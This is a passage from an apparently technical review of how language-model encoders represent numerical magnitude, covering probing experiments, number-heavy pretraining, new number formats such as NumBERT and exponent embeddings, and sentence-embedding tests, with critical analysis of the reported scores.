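Addition alone is not enough to match the number symbols of two languages. Every true sum stays true when its numbers are doubled, as when 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, so a model that learned only addition could match 3 in one language with 6 in the other and still get every sum right. Comparisons rule this out because doubling does not always preserve order. For example, 60 is larger than 50, but modulo 113 their doubles are 7 (120 minus 113) and 100.

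The results from the trained models largely fit this argument. When the models were trained only on addition, the average cosine similarity between matching numbers in the two languages was 0.015. It rose to 0.843 when they also had to pick the larger of two numbers. When they were trained only on subtraction, only zero matched well (0.907), because a number minus itself is always zero.

These differences affected how well a probe transferred between languages. Riemenschneider and Frank froze the models, trained a classifier in one language to recognise sums equal to 1, and tested it in the other. It scored 50%, the same as guessing, for models trained only on addition, and 74% for models that had also learned to pick the larger number. Even then, the match between languages was far from perfect, since an answer from one language read through the other language's output symbols was correct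 only 12.5% of the time.

The experiment also shows why a shared region of vector space is not enough to infer a shared number line. In the models trained on addition alone, the two languages' answers occupied almost the same small subspace, with an overlap of 0.944 out of 1, but the vectors for matching numbers pointed in unrelated directions. A multilingual encoder could likewise represent numbers from different languages in one region without placing "seven" near "sept".

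Real text gives an encoder more help than these invented languages did. It contains comparisons, translated passages and, most importantly, digits, which English, French, Danish and Japanese share. If an encoder links "seven" to "7" in English and "sept" to "7" in French, the shared digit could lead it to represent the two words similarly without any comparison of sizes. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical encoders, one with shared digits and one with a separate set of digits for each language.

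## Does more training on number-heavy text help?

Training an encoder on more number-heavy text seems to do little by itself to improve how it represents the size of numbers, and the evidence for also changing the training objective is mixed. Such text is an obvious thing to try because an encoder learns the size of numbers mostly from the text around them. Company filings are a natural source. *NFinBERT* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that numbers make up 4.8% of the tokens in one collection of filings, against 1.0% in a collection of blogs.

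### Static vectors retrained on sentences with numbers

Naik and colleagues ran the best-controlled test, using static word vectors. They took 56 million sentences containing numbers from English Wikipedia and Gigaword, and another 56 million sentences at random from the same sources. Each set had about 1.5 billion tokens. They trained GloVe, FastText and word2vec on each set separately with identical settings, so only the choice of sentences differed.

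The table gives the percentage of magnitude triples passed, out of 31,860 at each difficulty, and the R² of the nearest-neighbour experiment.

| Method and training sentences | One-against-all | Strict | Broad | Nearest-neighbour R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, with numbers | 0.01 | 49.5 | 72.8 | 0.12 |
| GloVe, random | 0.01 | 49.1 | 74.0 | 0.30 |
| FastText, with numbers | 0.09 | 51.1 | 96.7 | 0.73 |
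| FastText, random | 0.09 | 51.2 | 97.9 | 0.47 |
| word2vec, with numbers | 0.02 | 50.1 | 93.6 | 0.68 |
| word2vec, random | 0.02 | 49.4 | 94.2 | 0.65 |

Naik and colleagues found no significant difference on the triples and concluded that more numbers in the training text do not necessarily lead to better vectors. However, the triples were unlikely to reveal a modest benefit, because all six sets of vectors are close to chance on the strict tests and the broad tests depend heavily on whichever number is at the far end of the list. In the nearest-neighbour experiment, which leaves more room for improvement, training on sentences with numbers helped FastText a lot, hurt GloVe and made little difference to word2vec. Naik and colleagues give a single score for each, so these differences may be noise.

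The random sentences contain numbers too, so the two training sets also differ less than they may seem to. GloVe learned vectors for about 190,000 different numbers from the random sentences and 318,000 from the number-heavy ones. The clearest benefit of number-heavy text was therefore that GloVe learned vectors for more numbers. Encoders don't get this benefit, because they can already build a vector for any number from sub-word pieces.

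### Three versions of BERT

Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison with encoders. Besides BERT itself, they tested two models with the same architecture and further training:

- FinBERT, which Yang and colleagues presented in *FinBERT* (2020), continues BERT's ordinary training on 4.9 billion tokens of company filings, earnings calls and analyst reports. Its developers tested it only on classifying the sentiment of financial texts.
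- MWP-BERT has further training on maths word problems. Its developers, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *MWP-BERT*, added seven new objectives to the usual prediction of hidden words.

The difference between BERT and FinBERT therefore shows the effect of training on more text. MWP-BERT differs from both in its text and its training objectives, so its scores cannot show the effect of each separately.

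The test data were 7,087 numbers from financial tweets, divided into seven categories. Sums of money (2,646) and times or dates (2,062) were the most common, followed by percentages (1,060) and quantities (843). The rest were option prices, product numbers and technical indicators, such as a 200-day moving average. Guo and colleagues took each number's vector from the last layer. The table gives the average scores over the seven categories.

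| Test | BERT | FinBERT | MWP-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category, F1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Odd one out, accuracy | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Odd one out, position score | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Ordering, share of pairs correct | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Ordering, Spearman correlation | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

### Telling kinds of number apart

The first two tests concern the kind of number, not its size. For the category test, Guo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each category to identify its numbers when mixed with an equal number from the other six. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the probe misses members of the category or wrongly includes other numbers.

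All three models did well, and percentages were the easiest (0.98), probably because a percent sign nearly always follows. FinBERT was better than BERT at recognising sums of money (0.92 against 0.89) but worse at option prices (0.87 against 0.92). MWP-BERT's lower average comes mostly from product numbers, quantities and sums of money. Maths problems contain few product numbers, so MWP-BERT's further training may have weakened what BERT had learned about them.

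The odd-one-out test needs no training. Each of 6,966 groups contains seven numbers from one category and one from another. Guo and colleagues averaged each number's cosine similarity to the other seven, and the model passed if the outsider had the lowest average. Guessing would succeed one time in eight. The position score, which gives partial credit, is the outsider's rank by average similarity, counted from the most similar number and divided by eight. Guessing would give about 0.56.

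BERT has the highest average accuracy when every category counts equally, but when categories are weighted by their number of tweets, MWP-BERT comes first with 0.41, followed by BERT with 0.39 and FinBERT with 0.35. Neither kind of further training gives a clear advantage here.

### Ordering values along a line

The third test is the one that concerns size. It is the method mentioned earlier, which orders each category's numbers along a line from the smallest number's vector to the largest's. The direction of the line is the largest number's vector minus the smallest's, and each number's position along it is:

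position = (number's vector · direction) / length of direction

Suppose the smallest percentage, 1%, has the vector (1, 0), the largest, 100%, has (5, 0), and 50% has (2, 3). The direction from the smallest to the largest is (4, 0). The position of 50% along it is (2 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 4 = 2, which falls between 1 for 1% and 5 for 100%, so the order is right. The method's advantage over a plain distance comparison is that the second coordinate of 50% doesn't affect the result.

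This method's weakness is that the result depends entirely on two vectors. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Semantic projection*, using GloVe vectors to place animals and other things on scales such as size or danger. For size, they averaged the nine lines connecting "large", "big" and "huge" to "small", "little" and "tiny". A single line was, on average, at an angle of 57 degrees to the average of the other eight lines for the same scale, so the direction depended a good deal on the choice of words, even among near-synonyms.

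Guo and colleagues used one number at each end of the line, and the extremes of a category are the numbers most likely to be unusual. The largest sum of money in a set of tweets may be a company's market value or a typing error, and BERT probably splits it into several pieces. The line could then partly reflect differences in length or topic rather than size. A simple improvement would be to use the average of the ten smallest numbers at one end and the average of the ten largest at the other. Repeating the test with different end points would show how much the scores depend on them.

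### Scores that cannot both be right

The results for individual categories raise a bigger problem. The table gives the share of pairs in the right order, followed by the Spearman correlation.

| Category | BERT | FinBERT | MWP-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 0.60 / 0.43 | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.55 |
| Sums of money | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.46 / 0.73 | 0.41 / 0.28 |
| Option prices | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.49 / 0.48 |
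| Percentages | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Product numbers | 0.69 / 0.37 | 0.75 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.50 |
| Quantities | 0.71 / 0.38 | 0.63 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.51 |
| Times and dates | 0.58 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.31 | 0.50 / 0.52 |

BERT's two scores for sums of money, 0.40 and 0.60, are mathematically incompatible. If p is the share of pairs in the right order and there are no ties, Kendall's τ is 2p − 1. Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig (2015), in *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho*, give two bounds from the early 1950s that limit how far τ can differ from the Spearman correlation ρ:

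|3τ − 2ρ| ≤ 1

ρ ≤ 1 − (1 − τ)² / 2

If p = 0.40, then τ = −0.20, and the correlation is at most 0.20 by the first bound. By the second bound, a correlation of 0.60 requires at least 55% of pairs to be in the right order. In ordinary bell-shaped data with that correlation, about 71% of pairs would be in the right order.

All three models fall outside these bounds on sums of money, and BERT and MWP-BERT also fall clearly outside them on percentages. Together the two categories contain more than half of the numbers. At least one of the two measures must therefore contain an error or differ from its description. Counting tied pairs as mistakes would lower the share of correct pairs without lowering the correlation, but Guo and colleagues say they averaged the vectors of repeated numbers, which should leave no ties.

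The two measures favour different models, so it matters which one is wrong. FinBERT has the highest average share of correct pairs, and MWP-BERT has the highest average correlation. Guo and colleagues report that MWP-BERT's correlation is significantly higher than those of the other two models and suggest that MWP-BERT is the best choice for ordering values. But their significance test does not account for the choice of end points. MWP-BERT's lead also disappears when the average weights each category by its number of tweets. The correlations are then 0.47 for FinBERT, 0.45 for BERT and 0.44 for MWP-BERT, mainly because MWP-BERT does so badly on sums of money.

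Guo and colleagues also joined the vectors of FinBERT and MWP-BERT end to end to try to combine their strengths. The average correlation rose to 0.54, the highest of all, but the share of correct pairs fell to 0.49. A share of 0.49 allows a correlation of at most 0.47, so the averages are also inconsistent with each other. The ordering test is therefore poor evidence that either kind of further training helps.

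### What MWP-BERT's objectives reward

MWP-BERT would be a good test of number-aware training if its training had taught it the size of written numbers, but only one of its objectives has to do with size. Besides filling in hidden words, the model learns to make these predictions about a maths problem:

- how many numbers the problem contains, and whether each is a whole number;
- whether the answer is a whole number, whether each number in the problem is of the same type as the answer, and whether each is larger than the answer;
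- which operation connects two numbers in the solution, and how much they differ in depth in the equation when it is drawn as a tree.

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, workers have to make 660 clothes. They have made 75 a day for 5 days and have 3 days left, so they need to make (660 − 75 × 5) / 3 = 95 a day. For the size objective, the correct label is "larger than the answer" for 660 and "not larger" for 75, 5 and 3.

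A diagram by Liang and colleagues shows that the encoder's input contains placeholders instead of digits, as in "producing x1 clothes", and that the real values are used only to produce the labels. If the input contained the digits, the encoder could learn a little about size from such labels. Without them, it can still learn from the wording that a total is usually larger than a daily amount, but it doesn't learn to connect the token "660" with the value 660. This would explain why MWP-BERT has no clear advantage on tweets, where the digits are visible and the wording is different.

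Liang and colleagues also used their training objectives as probing tasks, with the encoder frozen. Accuracy at deciding whether a number was larger than the answer rose from 0.77 for BERT to 0.86 for MWP-BERT, and accuracy at choosing the operation between two numbers rose from 0.50 to 0.87. Some improvement is expected because MWP-BERT had trained on these tasks. The test problems also came from two Chinese collections that had supplied training problems, including every problem in one of them, so the scores may partly reflect memorization.

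### Numbers replaced by labels

Lin and colleagues also call NFinBERT number-aware, but its training removes the size of numbers. They took the management discussion sections of company filings from 1996 to 2013, about 839 million tokens, and replaced every number with one of 11 labels for its kind, such as money, date or percentage. The encoder therefore receives the same input for $5 and $1,000,000. NumBERT, by contrast, keeps the value of each number and changes only its notation.

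The labels make hidden words slightly easier to predict. NFinBERT predicted 77.6% of hidden words correctly, compared with 76.0% for a model that Lin and colleagues trained on the same filings with the numbers left in. This is probably because it is easier for a model to predict that a gap contains a sum of money than to predict the exact sum.

Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and both financial models to classify the kind of number in a sentence, or to label the sentence as having none. All three were correct about 91% of the time. They differed only in macro F1, which gives every kind of number equal weight. BERT scored 50.5 out of 100, the model trained on unchanged filings 56.1, and NFinBERT 57.7.

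Most of BERT's deficit came from three rare kinds of number on which it scored zero: phone numbers, ratios and a leftover category. The fine-tuning set had only 3,195 sentences, of which about two contained a phone number and six a ratio. The financial models evidently learned these kinds from very few examples, which is a benefit of training on financial text. The labels added only 1.6 points. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the models represent size, and there is no reason to expect their training to improve this.

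### Text or objective?

Liang and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of text and objective. They trained some versions of their Chinese encoder on only a subset of the objectives, then fine-tuned each version, with a decoder that writes equations, to solve problems from two collections.

| Further training before fine-tuning | Math23k | Ape-clean |
|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 89.4% | 80.4% |
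| Hidden words only | 89.8% | 80.1% |
| All eight objectives (MWP-BERT) | 91.2% | 81.3% |

Training on more maths problems with BERT's ordinary objective made almost no difference, while the new objectives raised accuracy by about a point on each collection. That gain is small, and it concerns solving problems rather than representing size. When Liang and colleagues trained with only the three objectives that require a known answer, leaving out the size-comparison objective lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on Math23k and 0.3 on Ape-clean, about the same as leaving out either of the other two.

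FinBERT's results also suggest that more text alone does little to improve how an encoder represents the size of numbers. Training on billions of extra tokens changed BERT's average ordering scores by only 0.01 and 0.02, although the flaws in that test could hide a larger effect. There is good reason to expect little improvement, because BERT's objective gives no credit for near misses, and "Revenue rose by 12 million dollars" would be just as natural with 13 or 120. More sentences like this teach an encoder that a number belongs in the gap and what kind of number it should be, but very little about how 12 relates to 13. This explanation fits the best-supported gains from financial text, which are in recognising sums of money and rare kinds of number.

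Changing how numbers appear in the text may work better than adding more text. Sharma and colleagues generated "anchors" from the distribution of the numbers in a corpus and added them to the numbers in the training text as hints about size. They report that the resulting vectors reflect numerical value significantly better. Veerendranath, Shah and Ghate (2024), in *Calc-CMU at SemEval-2024 Task 7*, instead changed the objective, training encoders to use a calculator, which doesn't directly reward representing size. They report better numeracy, but a model can often choose the right calculation from the wording alone, as NAQANet could.

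Changing the training objective therefore looks more promising than adding more text, but the argument for it is based more on how BERT's training works than on measured improvements in representing size. To settle the question, researchers would have to train two copies of an encoder on the same text with the digits visible. One would use BERT's usual objective, and the other would be penalized less for predicting 61 than for predicting 600 when the hidden number is 60. None of these studies made that comparison.

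## What do fine-tuning on number tasks and new number formats change?

Fine-tuning can make encoders almost perfect at comparing number words, and new number formats can make language models better at predicting missing numbers. But most of the evidence is task scores, which can improve for reasons other than a better representation of size.

### Learning to compare number words

In the four-language experiment, probes on frozen vectors mostly failed to compare number words. Johnson and colleagues also fine-tuned the same encoders to check that the tasks could be learned. After 20 passes through the training data, accuracy was above 99% on both tasks in every language except Danish, which reached 95% when the number names were in sentences. These figures may be slightly too high because they measured accuracy on the same validation examples they used to choose the training settings.

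This result shows that the encoders can learn the task, but not that their vectors contained the information before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so it could add information about 90 to the vectors for "halvfems" even if they had none before.

The training data made this easy because each number appears about 60 times in the 30,000 training pairs, or about 1,200 times over 20 epochs. Johnson and colleagues write that no two pairs use the same number, but 1,000 numbers are enough for only 500 such pairs. They presumably mean that no pair contains the same number twice.

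A fine-tuned encoder could get most of the way to 99% by memorizing a rank for each number's name. Even a program that treats the names as meaningless codes could estimate these ranks from 60 comparisons per number. The code for 700 would be the larger one in about 42 of its 60 pairs, and the code for 300 in about 18. Ranking all the codes by this share would put roughly 94% of new pairs in the right order. A program that also chained comparisons (if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C) would do better.

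Comparing only the hundreds digits would give about 95%, so this shortcut could explain the 95% for Danish sentences but not the 99%.

To test whether the models generalize to unseen numbers, researchers would have to keep some numbers out of all the training pairs, as Wallace and colleagues did with their probes. A model that had seen "seventy-three" and "six hundred and ten" but never "six hundred and seventy-three" would have to work out the value from the parts. Researchers could also fine-tune an encoder with random weights on the same pairs. If it also reached 99%, the original training on Wikipedia would not be needed to explain the result.

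### Scientific notation before training

Zhang and colleagues instead trained a new version of BERT, called NumBERT, after rewriting every number in the training text in scientific notation. For example, 314.1 became 3141 EXP 2, meaning 3.141 × 10², where EXP is a new token in the vocabulary. They kept BERT's architecture, training objectives and text sources (Wikipedia and books).

When a tokenizer splits a number into sub-word pieces, the value of a piece such as "79" depends on how many digits follow it. NumBERT's notation removes this problem by writing the power of ten at the end of each number, 2 for 799 and 3 for 7991, so it is visible however the tokenizer splits the other digits. The notation also gives 799 and 800 a token in common, the exponent 2. But it creates a new boundary between 999, whose exponent is 2, and 1,000, whose exponent is 3.

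NumBERT was meant to learn more about the size of objects. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work uses the example of a web page that gives the weight of African elephants as 5,000 to more than 14,000 pounds. In scientific notation, these numbers end in the exponents 3 and 4, so a model can associate "elephants" with those two tokens without working out the value from the digits.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested vectors for objects rather than numbers. They applied the linear probes described earlier to frozen vectors for sentences such as "The dog is heavy". The main probe gives a probability to each of 12 powers of ten. They compared these probabilities with how often each power of ten occurred in web text for the object in the sentence.

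They scored the probes in three ways. Accuracy is the share of objects for which the most probable power of ten is correct. Squared error compares the probabilities one power of ten at a time, and earth mover's distance also takes into account how far off the prediction is. For example, if a dog weighs tens of kilograms, a probe that puts all its probability on hundreds of kilograms gets the same accuracy and squared error as one that puts it all on hundreds of tonnes. The earth mover's distance is four times as large for the second probe, because its probability is four powers of ten away instead of one.

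The baseline in the table gives every object the average distribution of the training objects. Lower distances are better.

| Attribute | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, NumBERT | Distance, baseline | Distance, BERT | Distance, NumBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Mass | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| Price | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
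| Mass, animals only | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.053 |

NumBERT's distance is 6–9% lower than BERT's in every row. Its accuracy is slightly lower in three of the four rows, and its squared error is the same or 0.001 higher. Of the three measures, only distance supports Stanford AI Lab's description of NumBERT as significantly better at capturing scale.

The distances may also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues trained a second type of probe, which predicts a single value for each object. With this probe, every encoder had the same distance for length, 0.072, although accuracy ranged from 0.12 with word2vec to 0.24 with BERT. The encoders also tied on distance for mass and for price. Such exact ties are unlikely, so Zhang and colleagues may have miscalculated the distances, at least for this probe.

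The best evidence for NumBERT comes from applying the probes to new data without retraining them. On 1,522 human judgements, such as whether a person is heavier than a fox, the single-value probe was right 76% of the time with NumBERT and 71% with BERT. NumBERT's score is close to the 77% that Zhang and colleagues got by looking up the sizes directly in their web data. On Amazon prices, NumBERT was more accurate than BERT with both types of probe (0.18 against 0.14 with one, and 0.27 against 0.25 with the other).

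Differences in training could also affect the comparison. Zhang and colleagues retrained ordinary BERT with the same settings as NumBERT and found that the two did about equally well on general language tests, so the new notation seems to do little harm. But they do not say clearly whether the probing experiments used this retrained BERT or the original. They describe NumBERT's training as about 40 passes through the text, but the settings they list (a million steps with 64 sequences of up to 128 tokens) amount to only two or three. If the BERT in the table was the original and had trained for much longer, that difference, rather than notation, may explain NumBERT's slightly lower accuracy.

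### One vector for each power of ten

Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction*, fine-tuned BERT to predict hidden numbers in financial news. They replaced the digits of each visible number with an exponent embedding, a vector that depended only on the number's power of ten. So 710 and 799 had the same vector, while 71 had a different one. They converted number words into values first, so "5" and "five" were the same input.

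BERT with exponent embeddings predicted the right power of ten for 74.6% of hidden numbers, compared with 66.5% for a version that was not given any other numbers. This shows that nearby numbers are useful. Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not test BERT's ordinary sub-word pieces, so the result does not show that exponent embeddings are better than digits. A version in which a small network processed the digits one by one did about as well, at 74.4%, so the power of ten was apparently all the information the model needed for this task.

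The same experiment provides some evidence that the model uses the other numbers in its input. When Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick hid all of them at test time, accuracy fell to 62.2%. However, hiding a number removes more than its size, and the model had been trained with these numbers visible. A more informative test would be to replace "thirty million" with "thirty" and check whether the predicted number also gets smaller.

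Their comparison of training objectives also gives evidence on whether rewarding near misses helps. One objective penalized the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and true values. If the hidden number was 60, the penalty was 0.02 for predicting 61 and 2.3 for predicting 600. Another objective treated the powers of ten as separate categories, as BERT's training treats words, and rewarded closeness only within the right power of ten. The model trained with categories predicted the right power of ten more often (74.6% against 64.9%) and even had a smaller average logarithmic error (0.50 against 0.57).

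One likely reason is that a hidden number could often plausibly have very different sizes. In "The company reported __ in sales", the blank could be in the thousands or the billions. The logarithmic objective allows only one peak, so the model has to compromise between the two, whereas categories let it give both a high probability. Rewarding near misses therefore does not always improve prediction, although this comparison does not show which objective produces better vectors.

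### Exponent embeddings with BERT frozen

Thawani, Pujara and Ilievski (2021), in *Numeracy enhances the Literacy of Language Models*, compared exponent embeddings with sub-word pieces. They froze BERT's layers and trained only the number vectors and a new output layer to predict hidden words. They divided the range from 0.0001 to 1,000,000 into 200 steps on a logarithmic scale, with one vector for each step. For example, 799 and 800 share a vector, 710 is one step below them, and 71 is twenty steps below 710.

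The table gives the percentage of hidden words that the model predicted correctly.

| How BERT receives numbers | Wikipedia | Financial comments |
|---|---|---|
| One vector for all numbers | 64.0 | 57.4 |
| Sub-word pieces | 65.6 | 57.9 |
| The value, through a small network | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| The logarithm, through a small network | 64.7 | 58.7 |
| Exponent embeddings | 66.2 | 60.0 |

The first row is a baseline that removes the differences between numbers but leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Sub-word pieces add 1.5 points to this baseline on Wikipedia and 0.6 on financial comments, while exponent embeddings add 2.1 and 2.7. BERT's layers can therefore use size information when the input provides it in a convenient form, even though they were trained on ordinary digits.

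In one example, ordinary BERT predicted "statue" for the blank in both "The __ weighs 100 lbs" and "The __ weighs 10000 lbs". With exponent embeddings, it predicted "bomb" for 100 lbs and "car" for 10000 lbs.

The gain was less clear when the hidden word was a unit of measurement, such as "mm" or "miles", where size should matter most. The model's top guess was right 71.1% of the time with exponent embeddings and 72.3% with sub-word pieces, but with only about 717 such words, this difference could easily be chance. Exponent embeddings also gave the correct units a higher probability on average.

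Exponent embeddings beat the networks that received the value or its logarithm, even though those networks have the order of the numbers built in. Exponent embeddings start as unrelated vectors, so the model has to learn from text that the 137th step is close to the 138th. Learning each vector freely apparently helped more than having the order in advance.

### A vocabulary on a logarithmic scale

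A similar idea works for output. In the 2023 experiments on estimating numbers, Thawani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to fill a gap with one of a few new tokens, each covering a power-of-ten range, such as 10 to 100. They then took a fixed value within that range as the prediction. The table gives the percentage of predictions with the right power of ten for this log-scale vocabulary and for other ways of producing a number, including Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick's method, which also predicts the position within the range.

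| How BERT produces the number | Financial news | Sums of money | Scientific articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-word pieces | 63.6 | 29.1 | 68.0 |
| Single digits | 52.2 | 33.0 | 55.1 |
| Scientific notation | 52.5 | – | 71.1 |
| One token per power of ten | 74.4 | 57.1 | 81.2 |
| Power of ten, then position within it | 74.6 | 57.5 | 81.2 |

In one headline about earnings per share, the true value was $1.63. BERT predicted 1,000,000 with sub-word pieces and the range from 1 to 10 with the log-scale vocabulary.

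Scientific notation beat sub-word pieces on scientific articles but did much worse on financial news. It has no score on sums of money because at least half of its outputs were not valid numbers. Changing the notation alone evidently does not reliably improve a model that has already learned ordinary digits. NumBERT differs because it learned the new notation from the start.

The new vocabulary may not account for all of its 11-point lead on financial news. Thawani and colleagues also gave the models in the last two rows exponent embeddings for the numbers in their input, while the other models received sub-word pieces. Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick's earlier method reached 66.5% on the same data without any other numbers in its input, slightly more than the 63.6% for sub-word pieces with the other numbers included. So the new output probably accounts for some of the gain and the new input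 for much of the rest.

The measure also favours models with categories, because it checks only the power of ten, which those models learn to predict. When Thawani and colleagues measured the average logarithmic error instead, the gap on financial news was much smaller, with errors of 0.65 for the log-scale vocabulary and 0.68 for sub-word pieces. Choosing a better fixed value within each range lowered the error to 0.60, and predicting the position within the range lowered it to 0.50.

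### A neuron for the thousands

Thawani and colleagues also looked for single neurons that signal the size of a hidden number, using the model that predicts the power of ten and then the position within it. Each BERT layer has 3,072 neurons, and they counted a neuron as triggered if it was among the 50 most active in its layer at the position of the hidden number. They then checked how well a neuron's triggering predicted that the number was between 1,000 and 10,000.

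Neuron 650 in the tenth layer reached an F1 above 0.7, which is much better than chance. Always guessing the most common number gives the right power of ten 24% of the time. If that number is a recent year, as is likely, about 24% of the hidden numbers are in the thousands, and answering "thousands" every time would give an F1 of about 0.39.

Years are so common in this range that the neuron could also score well by being active wherever a year belongs, without responding to size. A model can learn that "She was born in __" takes a number in the thousands without learning that 1,990 is larger than 199. Researchers could check for this by testing the neuron only on quantities such as 4,000 barrels.

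The neuron is also weak evidence about ordinary BERT. Fine-tuning trained the model to predict powers of ten, so it may have created the neuron, and Thawani and colleagues report no comparison with BERT before fine-tuning. They also did not switch the neuron off to see whether predictions changed, so it is unclear whether the model uses it.

### Encoder-decoders

Later work on number formats has mostly moved away from encoders. Petrak, Moosavi and Gurevych (2022), in *Arithmetic-Based Pretraining*, worked with BART, T5 and Flan-T5, which are encoder-decoders, meaning that an encoder reads the text and a decoder writes the answer. They gave the models extra training with two objectives before fine-tuning:

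- The first makes the encoder's vectors for two versions of the same number more similar. For example, 108.89 can be split into single digits or into larger pieces such as "10", "8" and "89".
- The second hides a number that the model can infer from a related text or table by copying, ordering or arithmetic.

The first objective changes the vectors directly, but it does not train the model to represent size. It treats every other number in the same training batch as equally wrong, so it pushes 108.88 away from 108.89 just as it pushes 5 away. It should therefore help a model recognize the same number in two forms, but if anything it makes the model less likely to place close numbers together.

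Petrak and colleagues report large gains on some tasks. On DROP, the reading test from the 2019 work, the share of exact answers rose from 36.0% to 45.6% for BART and from 46.3% to 72.2% for Flan-T5, but only from 10.4% to 11.0% for T5. On a test of whether a statement follows from a table, BART rose from 33.3% to 67.2%. That test has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33.3%, and some of BART's gain may come from a failed fine-tuning run behind its first score.

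To separate the contributions, they measured how often BART could infer a hidden number exactly:

| Training | DROP | Biographies with tables |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 7.2% | 29.7% |
| Single digits and inferable numbers | 29.4% | 43.1% |
| The same, plus matching the two versions | 30.6% | 77.4% |

Matching the two versions of a number made little difference on DROP but helped a lot on the biographies. Most numbers in the biographies can be copied from the table, which requires recognizing the same number rather than comparing sizes. On DROP, splitting numbers into digits seems to have been essential, since training on inferable numbers without splitting them reached only 6.3%.

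### Value-aware tokens in decoders

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* tested a new number format on GPT-2, a decoder, which the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic and other number tasks. The format adds a value token before each number, so "14 apples" becomes a value token, "1", "4" and "apples". A small network calculates the value token's vector from the number's digits, sign and length. When GPT-2 writes a number itself, the value is not yet known, so a second network predicts the vector from the text so far.

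With the value token, GPT-2's share of exactly correct answers rose from 68.7% to 72.4%. The gain was largest for one-digit numbers (71.9% to 81.4%) and about three points for seven-digit numbers. Ordinary GPT-2 already received every number as single digits in this experiment, so the value token helped even without the irregular splitting that affects BERT. But the tests included multiplication, fractions and changes of notation as well as comparisons, so the average does not measure how well GPT-2 represents size.

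*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) represents each number as one token, based on its binary form. In the setting with the least training on any one task, a decoder using this format scored 0.98 out of 1 on division, up from 0.55 with one token per digit, and 0.98 on sorting, up from 0.93. Finding the smallest or largest number barely improved, because the score was already 0.99 with one token per digit. The score for calculating an average fell from 0.78 to 0.38. Most of the benefit was therefore in calculation rather than in telling which number was larger.

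### Better vectors or better scores?

Of these changes, only NumBERT's notation was part of an experiment that probed frozen vectors, and those vectors represented objects. The others improved task scores:

| Change | Type of model | Where the gain appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on comparisons, Johnson and colleagues | Encoders | Task accuracy |
| NumBERT, Zhang and colleagues | Encoder | Probes on frozen vectors for objects |
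| Exponent embeddings, Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick | Fine-tuned encoder | Predicting hidden numbers |
| Exponent embeddings, Thawani and colleagues | Frozen encoder with new number vectors | Predicting hidden words |
| Log-scale vocabulary, Thawani and colleagues | Fine-tuned encoder | Predicting hidden numbers |
| Arithmetic-based pretraining, Petrak and colleagues | Encoder-decoders | Reading, table and text-generation tasks |
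| Value token, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* | Decoder | Arithmetic and other number tasks |

Sharma and colleagues did evaluate vectors for numbers, but they added hints about size to the training text instead of replacing the number format.

Task scores can improve even when a number format loses detail. With one vector for each power of ten, 710 and 799 are identical in the input, so an encoder could not tell them apart in an isolated comparison. Ordinary BERT receives their digits, so it has a basis for distinguishing them. These formats make rough size easier to use, but BERT's vectors already represented rough size fairly well. They do not help with the order of close numbers, which was BERT's main weakness. Training a model to make values easier to decode does not necessarily improve its answers either. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* added a probe's error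 to the training objective for decoders and found no improvement.

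## Does the number survive when a whole sentence is encoded?

A search system often stores one vector for a whole sentence, so that vector has to represent the number along with all the other words. A linear probe can recover much of the number's value from most such vectors, but the value has little effect on which sentences' vectors are close together. The main evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who tested 13 models that turn texts into vectors. They also trained probes but interpreted the probes' scores backwards.

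### Two answers that differ only in the number

Deng and colleagues took real questions about financial data and kept 545 that contained exactly one number and an "above" or "below" condition, leaving out questions about dates. A language model then wrote the opposite version of each question. From these they selected 1,000 questions, half of each kind, and had the language model write a right and a wrong answer to each. One triple reads:

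- Question: "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?"
- Right answer: "Stock ABC has a P/E of 220."
- Wrong answer: "Stock ABC has a P/E of 180."

A P/E ratio is a share's price divided by the company's earnings per share. A model passes if the question's vector has a higher cosine similarity with the right answer's vector than with the wrong answer's. The test resembles the original contrastive triples but uses whole sentences instead of single numbers.

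The original questions use whole numbers from 1 to 999, and 17 other versions use different formats. Across all 18 versions, the 13 models averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The five encoders averaged 51%, and six models built on large decoders averaged 56%. The remaining two models were OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Fin-E5, a model adapted to finance.

The table gives the average accuracy in percent for some of the formats.

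| Format | Example | Encoders | Built on decoders | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, 1–999 | 235 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| One digit | 8 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 55.9 |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 51.1 |
| One digit, divided by 10 | 0.8 | 52.1 | 68.4 | 61.6 |
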